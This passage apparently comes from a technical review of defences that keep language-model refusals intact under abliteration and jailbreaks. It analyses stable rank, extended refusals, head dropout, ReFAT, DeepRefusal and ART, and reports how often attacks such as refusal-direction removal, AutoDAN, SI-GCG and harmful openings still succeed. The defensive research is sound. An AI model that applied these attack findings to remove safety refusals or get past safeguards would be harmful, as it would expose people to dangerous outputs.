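Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of $102/100 = 1.02$, and values of 6, 6 and 5 give $97/36 \approx 2.69$. Removing the strongest direction eliminates 98% of the squared signal in the first case and 37% in the second. Removing all three directions eliminates all of it in both cases, so a stable rank of 2.69 offers little protection against an attacker who removes several directions. In OLMo-2-1B, Labunets found stable ranks between about 1 and 3 for sets of 60 harmful prompts.

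For the opening tokens of the training answers, the formula becomes very simple. Mark each answer's first token with a 1 in a table of all possible tokens, and the stable rank of that table is

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the share of answers with the most common opening. Forty refusals divided equally among eight openings give 8. If half of them begin with "I", the result is 2, however varied the other half are. A defender should therefore reduce the share of the commonest opening before adding rare ones.

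Variety in the answers doesn't carry over fully to the activations. As a rough model, suppose each harmful prompt's row in $M$ has a part of length $c$ that all refusals share and a part of length $u$ that depends on the opening, with all these parts at right angles. With $m$ equally common openings,

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{c^2 + u^2}{c^2 + u^2/m}.$$

If the two parts are equally long, sixteen openings give a stable rank of 1.88, and it stays below 2 however many openings are used. Removing the average difference eliminates 53% of the squared signal, and the rest is mostly about which opening to use. This remainder may still be enough to make the model refuse, since a reply that starts with "Sorry" usually goes on to decline, but stable rank alone can't show whether it is.

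*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that the refusal directions it estimates mainly track the reason a model gives for refusing. Steering Gemma-2-9B along such a direction changed the kind of refusal, but the model still refused in almost every case. Training on more varied refusals could therefore add directions for style without adding independent ways to refuse.

### Training on varied openings

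Labunets first looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-1B without training it. The test used nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that the model refused. Each set was paired with refusals from the dataset, which had between 1 and 16 different opening words per set. In sets with more openings, the stable rank of the activations was higher and removing the refusal direction reduced refusals slightly less. But the prompts also differed between sets, so a wider range of topics could have produced the same result. The model's own refusals were much less varied than the dataset's.

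In the second experiment, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, which it had been answering. Each copy was trained on refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, in near-equal numbers. To compare copies with similar refusal rates, Labunets used the first checkpoint of each that refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals to the attack.

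Labunets also tracked the attack during training for two of the copies. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, as seems likely, the drops are 22 and 15 questions, a difference of seven.

In both copies, the attack worked best during a short period when the model was first learning to refuse, and became less effective as training went on. Defenders might therefore get as much protection from training longer on the same refusals as from varying them. In the released versions of OLMo-2-1B, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals much more in the later versions than in the one released after supervised fine-tuning. Stable rank doesn't explain this difference, since it was largely the same across these versions.

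The experiments also cover only one model, which has a billion parameters. They compute the loss on the first token only and remove a single direction. Labunets estimated that direction from the same prompts used to test the attack, which favours the attacker. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some wider support. It compared versions of SmolLM2-1.7B pretrained on different kinds of safety data. A version trained on filtered text and on unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the attack, but stopped refusing many of them afterwards. Adding example refusals, or tags that mark harmful text, made the model more resistant. Refusals fell least in the version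 trained with all of these types of data.

The result fits the hypothesis, but the attack may have been weak. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each class's own average from its activations before looking for the main direction. This would erase the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which usually defines the refusal direction. The attack had no effect on Qwen3, and the test used only 50 harmful prompts.

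### Has the signal spread or moved?

Extended refusals could survive the attack even if the training doesn't spread the refusal signal more widely through the model. An ordinary refusal begins at the first word of the answer, so the signal must be present by the end of the prompt, where attackers usually measure its direction. After extended-refusal training, the answer begins with an overview of the topic, much as a helpful answer might. The refusal signal may not appear until the end of that overview, in which case a measurement at the end of the prompt could miss it.

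Abliteration removes a direction at every position, so a late refusal would survive only if it relied on a different direction from the one measured at the prompt. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ along direction $a$ at the end of the prompt, but the model's refusal a paragraph later depends on direction $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, removing $a$ leaves the refusal intact. However, $b$ is still a single direction, and an attacker could find it by measuring where the refusal occurs.

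Abu Shairah and colleagues argue for spreading on the basis of distances. They measured how far apart the average final-layer activations on harmful and harmless prompts were, before and after the attack:

| Model | Original, before → after | Extended, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 112.0 → 83.3 (−26%) | 74.6 → 61.0 (−18%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.9 → 67.0 (−34%) | 79.6 → 71.9 (−10%) |
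| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3 → 47.5 (−38%) | 75.0 → 65.0 (−13%) |

The attack reduced the distance less in the defended models, and the researchers conclude that these models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But distance is a poor guide to refusal. The attacked original Llama-2 had a distance of 83.3 and refused only 20.7% of requests, while the attacked extended version had a distance of 61.0 and refused 92.7%. We would also expect smaller reductions if the attacker had removed a direction that no longer had much to do with refusal.

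Other work makes a late refusal plausible. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) found that a loss computed over the whole answer let a model start by agreeing and switch to refusing mid-sentence. They had to add a separate loss term for the first token to prevent this. Training on extended refusals deliberately teaches a model to delay its refusal, as does safety-recovery augmentation.

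*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes refusal in a multilingual model as building up while the model writes. Adding a harm-detection direction during a single pass through the network had no lasting effect. Adding it again at every new token restored about 65% of refusals.

Training can also move a refusal signal to another layer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved the signal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions.

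Changing the order of the three parts would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the refusals as written and another on versions that put the explicit refusal first, followed by the same overview and reasons. If the second copy resisted the attack equally well, the position of the explicit refusal would not explain the protection. Researchers could also estimate the direction from activations just before the model declines. If removing that direction stopped the refusals, the signal would have moved, and an attacker who measured there could defeat the defence. Brugere and colleagues note that nobody has tested the method against a different way of estimating the direction.

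*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests another way to locate the decision. The method cuts a model's reasoning after each sentence, generates ten continuations from each cut, and scores how harmful they are. It works on prompts whose outcome varies between runs. The extended-refusal models refused every test prompt before the attack, so researchers would need to use the attacked copies.

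Even if the signal were spread over more directions, it might not be spread over more heads. In OLMo-2-1B, a single attention head can write along up to 128 independent directions, so one head could produce a signal with any of the stable ranks that Labunets measured. Neither study removed any heads.

### What the judge counts as a refusal

The extended-refusal results also depend on how the judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, classifies long answers. The score is called a refusal rate, but the judge labeled each reply safe or unsafe. If the attack removed only the explicit refusal and left the overview and the ethical reasons in place, the reply would be harmless and correctly labeled safe, but the model would no longer be refusing. It would be protected by a tendency to answer harmful questions with general remarks, which a more insistent follow-up question might overcome.

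The opposite error would be worse. A judge might call a reply safe because it contains a refusal, even if the overview before the refusal gives useful detail about how to do the harmful thing.

A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave broadly similar results for the attacked models: 90.4% for Llama-2, 94.6% for the larger Qwen and 89.3% for the smaller one. Abu Shairah and colleagues say the two classifiers differ by at most 4 points, but on the smaller Qwen they differ by 7.4. Both classifiers assess safety, so their agreement doesn't show how many replies contained a refusal.

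Automatic judges are known to have difficulty with mixed replies. When Agnihotri and colleagues compared automatic judges with people on 200 replies, typical errors involved answers that open with a caution and then give substantive guidance. ChatGPT-5's judgments had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human labels, compared with 0.75 for a list of refusal phrases. Labunets used WildGuard, a safety classifier whose agreement with human labels was 0.61 in a comparison that Young cites, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

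*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives its judge stricter instructions. The judge must quote the first words in which the model explicitly declines, and a warning, a lecture or a safer suggestion doesn't count by itself. Applying this rule to the attacked extended-refusal models would separate real refusals from harmless evasions, and the position of the quoted words would show how late each refusal comes. The overview before the refusal would still need a separate check for harmful detail.

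## Why regularisation may not be enough, and what head dropout adds

Training on new prompts and new refusals leaves every attention head switched on. Regularisation such as weight penalties and dropout acts on the network itself and adds little overhead, but it mostly limits the damage from a typical disturbance. It may therefore not create the redundancy needed to withstand an attacker, who picks the most damaging disturbance.

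### Random damage and chosen damage

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how far apart the two can be. Take a linear model that scores an image of $n$ pixels with weights $w$, and let an attacker change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker does best by moving every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by

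$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the pixels move up or down at random instead, most of the changes cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change is about $\epsilon\, m \sqrt{n}$. Images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so the chosen change is 28 times as large as the typical random one.

Training on random noise prepares a model poorly for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. After training with random noise of the same size, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also conclude that dropout gives no significant protection.

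Weight penalties are a harder case, because some of them do address the worst case. For a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ and offset $b$, the loss under the most damaging change is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon \lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\big)\Big], \qquad \lVert w\rVert_1 = \sum_i |w_i|.$$

An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the same sum, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, to the ordinary loss. It is stricter than adversarial training because it still applies after the model's predictions have become confident. On a deeper network, a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong, leaving more than 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit.

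*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) similarly concludes that weight decay can eventually make a model robust, but only with relatively poor accuracy on clean data. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) objects that researchers dismissed regularisation after trying only modest penalties. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) adds that weight decay is less tied to one kind of attack than adversarial training is.

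That dispute is about changes to images, and a penalty that limits how much a pixel can affect the output does not necessarily do the same for an attention head.

### What a weight penalty does to heads

In the toy models of refusal, a penalty on squared weights favoured Model B, which adds two heads' outputs, over Model A, which doubles one head's output. But that comparison gave each head a single weight. In a transformer, what a head contributes passes through two trained matrices, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it. Shrink each matrix to a single number, $v$ and $o$, so that the head contributes $c = vo$. The cheapest way to produce a given $c$ makes the two numbers equal in size, and the penalty is then

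$$\min_{vo = c}\,(v^2 + o^2) = 2|c|.$$

Model A needs one contribution of 2 and Model B needs two contributions of 1, so the total penalty is 4 for each. The penalty no longer favours B, and dividing the work among sixteen heads would not change that. Each extra head also needs weights that determine which words it attends to, so the full penalty may be lower for A.

Real heads serve many tasks at once, so weight decay could affect them differently than in this sketch. Still, a defender has no good reason to expect an ordinary weight penalty to create backup heads.

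### Eight heads and random dropout

Dropout is closer to the attack because it removes components. Suppose a model's refusals depend on eight heads. An attacker who knows which heads they are removes all eight on every pass. Training that switches each head off independently with probability $q$ removes all eight together in only a fraction $q^8$ of passes. That is 1 pass in 256 at $q = 0.5$, and 1 in 100 million at $q = 0.1$, a common dropout rate for transformers.

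The bound given earlier for data augmentation also gives a guarantee for head dropout, if we assume that removing further heads never lowers the loss and ignore the rescaling that usually accompanies dropout. If the average training loss under dropout at 0.5 is $\eta$, the loss with any eight heads removed is at most $256\eta$. If an attacker removes 50 heads, the factor rises to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, which makes the guarantee worthless.

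A supporter of dropout can reply that training can reward backups without removing all eight heads at once. At a dropout rate of 0.5, at least four of the eight are off in 64% of passes, so a model that refuses less firmly without them incurs a higher loss most of the time. At a rate of 0.1, four or more are off in only 0.5% of passes.

The toy loss can quantify this reply. Suppose $n$ heads contribute equally to a total score of 2, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 0.5. During training, dropout scales up the remaining heads so that the average score stays at 2.

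| Heads sharing the refusal | Training loss, dropout 0.5 | Training loss, dropout 0.1 | Score after an attacker removes eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.68 |

With head dropout, spreading refusal across more heads lowers the loss, but the benefit shrinks quickly. At a dropout rate of 0.5, going from one head to eight lowers the loss by 0.26, while going from eight to sixteen lowers it by only 0.02. Yet the second step determines whether the model still refuses after the attack. At a rate of 0.1, that step lowers the loss by only about 0.002, which other pressures in training could easily outweigh.

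Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, similarly argued that a network can survive dropout by copying information to a few more units, but gains nothing from making more copies than the dropout rate requires. They trained small networks on MNIST with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.3, then removed units in random order. The networks lost little accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels.

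The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so the prediction held clearly only where the network had to memorise. The experiment also removed units at random, so it provides little evidence about removing a chosen set, which could do damage even when the fraction removed is well below the dropout rate used in training.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) gives the reply some support. Adding 50% dropout to one layer of an image classifier reduced the information each unit carried about the image's class, but also lowered accuracy by 2%.

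Ordinary dropout does not always protect transformers even against dropout during testing. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 small transformers on true-or-false questions and left dropout on at 0.1 during testing. Ten became less accurate, and the worst fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. However, this kind of dropout switches off individual attention weights and features, not whole heads.

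### Earlier work on attention

*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) directly tests BERT models trained with random masking against a targeted attack. The training method, S-Attend, masks attention weights at random during fine-tuning. The attack uses gradients to choose which attention weights to mask during testing. The table shows how often the attack made the model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly. DREAM tests comprehension of dialogues, ReClor tests logical reasoning, and FreeLB is a form of adversarial training.

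| Test set and share masked | Ordinary training (%) | S-Attend (%) | FreeLB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, 1% | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| ReClor, 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DREAM, 0.1% | 91.2 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| ReClor, 0.1% | 99.6 | 87.1 | 100.0 |

Random masking helped a little when the attacker could mask very few weights, and hardly at all otherwise. Liong and colleagues acknowledge that attention remains vulnerable.

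S-Attend did far better against word substitutions. On ReClor, accuracy on texts altered by one such attack rose from 0.8% to 51.4%, almost the model's accuracy on clean text. The description suggests that the altered texts came from a prepared test set. If so, the attack was not aimed at the S-Attend model. A defender who saw only the word-substitution scores would badly overestimate how well the attention mechanism withstands attack.

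Replacing the random noise with a worst-case change is the obvious next step. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, a study first released in 2020, did so for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention scores, they add

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

to the scores during training. They included a control with random noise, and it explains most of the gain in accuracy. On film reviews, the F1 score was 79.3 with ordinary training, 81.9 with random noise and 81.7 with the worst-case change. A refined version reached 82.2. They measured accuracy on ordinary text and how well attention matched the importance of each word, but did not attack the attention of the finished models.

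### A limit on the stability of attention

A mathematical result from May 2026 concerns attention maps, which some researchers use to explain a model's decision by showing where it attended. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, ask how far a small change to the input can move such a map. The answer depends on entropy, which is high when attention spreads evenly over the input and low when it concentrates on a few parts:

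$$\mathrm{Ent}(a) = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i.$$

The largest possible shift in attention provably grows as the minimum entropy a layer can reach decreases. With two tokens and no lower limit on entropy, attention can shift from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. If entropy cannot fall below 0.61, the largest shift is from about $(0.7, 0.3)$ to $(0.3, 0.7)$, a distance of 0.57.

Regularisation that smooths the model's response to its input does not generally remove this limit. In experiments, training with a higher learning rate made gradient-based explanations more stable, but it lowered the entropy of attention and made attention maps less stable. Replacing normalised attention with an unnormalised form restored the benefit.

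Some kinds of regularisation might still work. The minimum entropy falls as the matrices that produce the attention scores grow, so a penalty that kept those matrices small could raise it. However, spreading a head's attention more widely would make it worse at picking out the words that make a request harmful.

The result also comes from a setting very different from component-targeted attacks on language models. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested attention in image classifiers trained from scratch, and their attacker changes the input to alter an explanation. An attacker who removes a head sets its output to zero, regardless of the head's entropy. The result is most relevant to text attacks that draw a head's attention away from the instruction, as Arditi and colleagues' optimised string did in Qwen.

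### Dropping whole heads during refusal training

Huang and colleagues applied dropout to whole attention heads in chat models, with the explicit aim of spreading refusal over more of them. They call the method attention head-level dropout (AHD). In every layer, just before the heads' results pass through the output matrix, the method keeps each head with probability $1-\beta$ and scales up the heads it keeps:

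$$\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h, \qquad m_h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-\beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The scaling keeps the expected total unchanged. The same heads are dropped for all tokens and examples in a batch, and the finished model runs with every head on. Dropout applies to all layers because choosing layers from a ranking could tie the method to one model's layout.

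The training data follow the recipe of Qi and colleagues, without the harmful openings. One part, $D_H$, contains 256 harmful instructions, each with the model's own response. The other, $D_B$, contains harmless instructions from Alpaca, again with the model's own responses. The objective combines them:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_1}(y\mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_2}(y\mid x)\big],$$

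where $\pi_{\theta,\beta}$ is the model with head dropout at rate $\beta$. The researchers set $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, so the model practises refusing with half its heads missing and answers harmless requests with all of them. In Llama-2, about 512 of the 1,024 heads are off at each step on harmful data. They chose such a high rate because they were working with models that already had concentrated refusal, and they wanted to force a redistribution.

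They trained four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for ten epochs, then attacked them with published jailbreak code. AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA evolve natural-sounding prompts, SI-GCG optimises a suffix, and the adaptive attack combines random search with the model's output probabilities. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
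|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38.0 → 0.7 | 71.0 → 0 | 80.0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74.0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2.0 | 81.0 → 0 | 100 → 2.0 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21.0 | 75.0 → 8.0 | 100 → 4.0 |

These are large reductions, and only Qwen-2 remained clearly vulnerable. The AutoDAN figures may somewhat overstate the protection. AutoDAN's code counts an attack as successful when the reply contains no refusal phrases, so it may stop at a reply that gives no harmful help. Llama Guard 3, the final judge, would then count that reply as safe, although a longer search might have succeeded.

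The defended models did not achieve this by refusing much more often. The next table shows their general knowledge scores and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests they refused.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
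| Qwen-2 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The largest loss across seven benchmarks of general ability was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on a set of school science questions. Some of the small losses may come from the narrow range of harmless training data.

### Removing heads from the defended models

Huang and colleagues repeated their head-removal test on the trained models to check whether refusal now involves more heads, which the jailbreak scores alone can't show. They computed a new refusal direction for each model and ranked its heads again for every harmful prompt, so the test did not rely on an outdated list of targets. As they removed more heads, harmful replies increased much more gradually than before. They published the result as curves without listing the values.

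This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce a chat model's dependence on a few heads. It goes beyond what random dropout guarantees, since the test removes the highest-scoring heads instead of a random selection. But if the training made the direction scores more even, the highest-scoring heads may no longer be the most damaging ones to remove, and the curve would look flatter than it should. A greedy search on one defended model would help settle this.

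The test also switches heads off, just as head dropout did during training. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, flattening a head did far more harm to Llama-2 than switching it off, but head dropout doesn't train a model to handle the misleading output of a flattened head.

### Did the dropout do it?

The defended models received both head dropout and extra refusal training, while the comparison models received neither. Huang and colleagues do not report a control trained on the same data without head dropout ($\beta_1 = 0$). They mention lower dropout rates only in a footnote, where they report that 0.1 and 0.3 can cause overfitting and a notable loss of general ability. They don't report how safe those models were.

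Refusal training can protect a model substantially even without head dropout. Qi and colleagues used the same number of harmful examples and the same $\alpha$, and after their training optimised suffixes succeeded at most about half as often as before. In Brugere and colleagues' experiments, training on data alone roughly halved the harm from removing the refusal direction. Refusal training could therefore also account for some of the improvement from AHD.

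Dropout still seems likely to have caused a substantial part of the change. AHD trains a model on its own responses, which are already likely under that model, so with every head on, the loss should start low and leave little to learn. Switching off half the heads makes the same responses harder for the model to predict. Only the missing control would show how much of the change came from dropout.

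It is less certain how the dropout worked, because training may have been too short for the model to adapt to losing a particular set of heads. If each batch of 20 contained only harmful examples, ten epochs on 256 examples would take about 130 steps. All examples in a batch share the same missing heads, so the expected number of steps with any given set of eight off together would be about 0.5 over the whole run. The redundancy would have to come almost entirely from steps in which only some of the important heads were off, as the supporter of dropout argues.

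Training applies head dropout only to harmful requests, which also allows a shortcut. A model could learn to refuse whenever its internal signals look damaged, without spreading the detection of harm across more heads. Removing heads would then trigger refusals, and the curves would improve even though detection was no more robust. Researchers could test for this by removing heads while asking harmless questions and counting the refusals. The published over-refusal test kept every head on. Using some dropout on harmless data would prevent the shortcut but might lower general ability.

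Refusal could also have moved into the MLPs instead of spreading. AHD never drops MLPs, so training can lower the loss by making them write more of the refusal signal. That would protect refusal against the loss of heads but might leave it vulnerable to attacks on a few MLP neurons. A control that dropped MLP units at the same rate would help show whether it matters that AHD drops heads.

There is no particular reason to expect head dropout to protect against directional ablation either, because all the heads it recruits can write refusal along the same direction. Huang and colleagues had already computed that direction for each defended model to rank the heads. They could have tested for this protection without any new training by projecting the direction out and counting the refusals.

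## Training with the component removed or altered

An altered prompt encourages a model to build a backup for an attention head only if the alteration turns off that head. A defender can ensure that a component is off, however the prompt is worded, by removing it during training. Head dropout removes heads at random. Most other methods remove the refusal direction, and the rest remove other specific components.

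In outline, such training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta\setminus S}(x),\,y_{\text{refuse}}\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y_{\text{answer}}\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is what the training removes and $\lambda$ sets how much the harmless examples count. Ideally $S$ would be the most damaging choice for each prompt, but nobody can compute that. Each method substitutes a cheaper choice, and the model learns to withstand it. Whether the model also withstands an attacker depends on how closely the attacker's choice resembles the one used in training.

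Latent adversarial training searches for the damage. For each harmful prompt, an inner loop looks for a small vector $\delta$ which, added to the activations $H_x$, makes a harmful answer $y_c$ more likely than a refusal $y_r$. The model then trains to refuse with $\delta$ in place:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid H_x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_c\mid H_x+\delta)}\Big].$$

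The method needs both a harmful answer and a refusal for each prompt. It also assumes that the attack is limited in size, but directional ablation removes a component however large it is. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that the search raises the computation for each weight update to 11 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary fine-tuning. When they removed the refusal direction from models trained this way, Gemma-2-9B gave no harmful answers, but Llama-3-8B answered 51.5% of harmful requests.

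### ReFAT: removing the direction instead of searching

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with a single projection. Their method, ReFAT, is based on the idea that jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction, so removing that direction imitates their effect.

They tested this idea in two ways. First, they measured how successful prompts from four kinds of jailbreak shifted the activations of three models. On average, the shift pointed away from refusal more clearly than chance would predict. Even a weak alignment would pass this test, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. In the second, stronger test, they reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value on plain harmful prompts, and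 the jailbreaks effectively stopped working.

In each training batch, ReFAT computes the refusal direction from a fresh sample of harmful and harmless instructions. It then changes the activations on the harmful ones and trains the model to refuse them anyway:

$$h' = h - \hat r\hat r^{\top}h + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\hat r\hat r^{\top}h\big].$$

The last term matters because the average value of harmless prompts along the direction may not be zero. If that average is 3 and a harmful prompt has a value of 8, ReFAT changes the 8 to 3. In early experiments, changing the value to zero instead made the models noticeably worse, possibly because this produced activations that never occur in normal use.

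ReFAT recomputes the direction for every batch, so the direction stays current as the model changes. Yu and colleagues report that it consistently lowered the success of a range of attacks on three models while preserving abilities such as question answering. Training requires harmful instructions paired with refusals, plus harmless instructions. Its threat model is an attacker who writes prompts, and Brugere and colleagues found that it gave Qwen2.5-7B little protection against an actual weight edit.

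### What kind of backup survives

Removing the average difference is a harsher test than removing one signal among several. Since $r$ is the whole difference between the two averages, projecting it out leaves no average difference at that layer and position:

$$r - \hat r\hat r^{\top}r = 0.$$

Suppose a model has two signals of harm along perpendicular directions, and every harmful prompt triggers both. Harmful prompts are then at $(1, 1)$ and harmless ones at $(0, 0)$. The refusal direction is the diagonal, and removing it moves the harmful prompts to $(0, 0)$. This removes both signals, although neither lies exactly along the diagonal.

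Now suppose half of the harmful prompts trigger only the first signal, at $(2, 0)$, and half only the second, at $(0, 2)$. The average is still $(1, 1)$, but removing the diagonal direction leaves the prompts at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. A later MLP can still distinguish both groups from $(0, 0)$.

To survive this attack, a model therefore needs signals that differ between harmful prompts, or signals at other layers or positions, where the average difference may point in another direction. Varied harmful prompts are useful even in training that acts on the model's internals, because if the prompts all trigger the same signals, the model has no others to use when the training removes them.

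### DeepRefusal: random layers and positions

DeepRefusal, a 2025 method, computes the refusal direction once, before training. According to Coalson and Hong, it then removes that direction at random layers and token positions while the model learns to refuse. It also trains the model to refuse when its answer already has a harmful opening. It is therefore designed to stop an attacker who suppresses one direction or writes the start of the answer. Each weight update takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

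An attacker removes the direction from every layer at once, which random removal during training almost never does. If training removed it from each of 32 layers independently with probability one half, all 32 would lose it in about one pass in 4 billion. In the other passes, any layer that keeps the direction can write the signal again after an earlier layer has lost it.

DeepRefusal nonetheless held up fairly well when Coalson and Hong removed directions everywhere. After they removed the average-difference direction, four defended models answered 0% to 16% of harmful requests, compared with 60% to 92% for the undefended ones. Removing directions found by gradient search raised the defended models' range to 2.5% to 37.5%. DeepRefusal seems to protect best against removal of the kind of direction it trained on.

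### ART: the most damaging layer

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines TAR and SEAM, two safeguards that developers use to stop attackers from fine-tuning a model on harmful data. Neither safeguard accounts for abliteration. On one set of harmful questions, abliteration raised the share answered by a SEAM-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 73%.

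Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), runs the attack inside each training step:

1. Compute a refusal direction at every layer.
2. Edit one layer at a time to remove that layer's direction, and measure how much more likely each edit makes a set of harmful answers.
3. Keep the most damaging edit, and compute the change in weights that would make the harmful answers less likely in the edited model.
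4. Apply that change to the unedited weights, together with a term that keeps desirable answers likely.

If $\mathrm{CE}$ is the edited model's loss on the harmful answers, the third step minimises

$$L_{\text{ar}} = -\log(\mathrm{CE} + \varepsilon).$$

The gradient is proportional to $1/(\mathrm{CE}+\varepsilon)$, so it is about a fifth as large at a loss of 10 as at a loss of 2. Training therefore makes smaller updates once the harmful answers have become unlikely.

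ART comes closer to a worst case than ReFAT or DeepRefusal because it compares layers before choosing one. However, it still covers only edits to a single layer, whereas standard abliteration edits them all. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse, while ART only makes harmful answers less likely, so its training data must include written harmful answers. It does not specify what the model should write instead. Kuo and colleagues left refusals out because they found that training on them made models refuse more harmless requests.

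When Brugere and colleagues asked an ART-trained model for help with a controversial blog headline, a harmless request, it replied that it wasn't sure what the words "controversial" and "strong emotions" meant. The missing target may explain this odd reply.

The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that Gemma-3-1B answered, before and after adding ART.

| Other safeguard | Harmful opening | Abliteration | Both attacks |
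|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 → 5 | 93 → 49 | 96 → 67 |
| SEAM | 16 → 2 | 80 → 64 | 76 → 68 |
| TAR | 4 → 1 | 76 → 55 | 66 → 56 |

Abliteration still succeeded on about half to two thirds of the questions, with or without a fixed sentence added to the start of the answer. For the model with ART alone, adding that sentence undid much of the defence's gain.

Kuo and colleagues tried every layer at three strengths and counted a question as answered if any attempt worked, which favours the attacker. But this scoring explains only part of the remaining failures. On the SEAM-trained Llama, a single setting chosen in advance succeeded on 58% of the questions, compared with 73% when success with any of the 96 settings counted.

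On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered the success of abliteration by 34 points but did not protect against fine-tuning attacks. On Gemma, ART raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11% when used alone and from 3% to 9% when combined with SEAM, but lowered it from 13.5% to 5% when combined with TAR.

### Training with and without the simulated attack

A controlled experiment in *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) helps to show how much the simulated removal adds to the effect of the data. Russinovich trained copies of Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker string in reply to certain prompts. He trained half of the copies with abliteration simulated and half in the ordinary way, and he also trained both groups to keep the intact model's usual behaviour.

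After ordinary training, the marker appeared in 78.31% of replies from the intact model and 0.14% of replies after a real abliteration attack. After training under the simulated attack, it appeared in 0.55% of replies from the intact model and 99.98% of replies after the real attack. Each figure covers three training runs with 101 new prompts per run.

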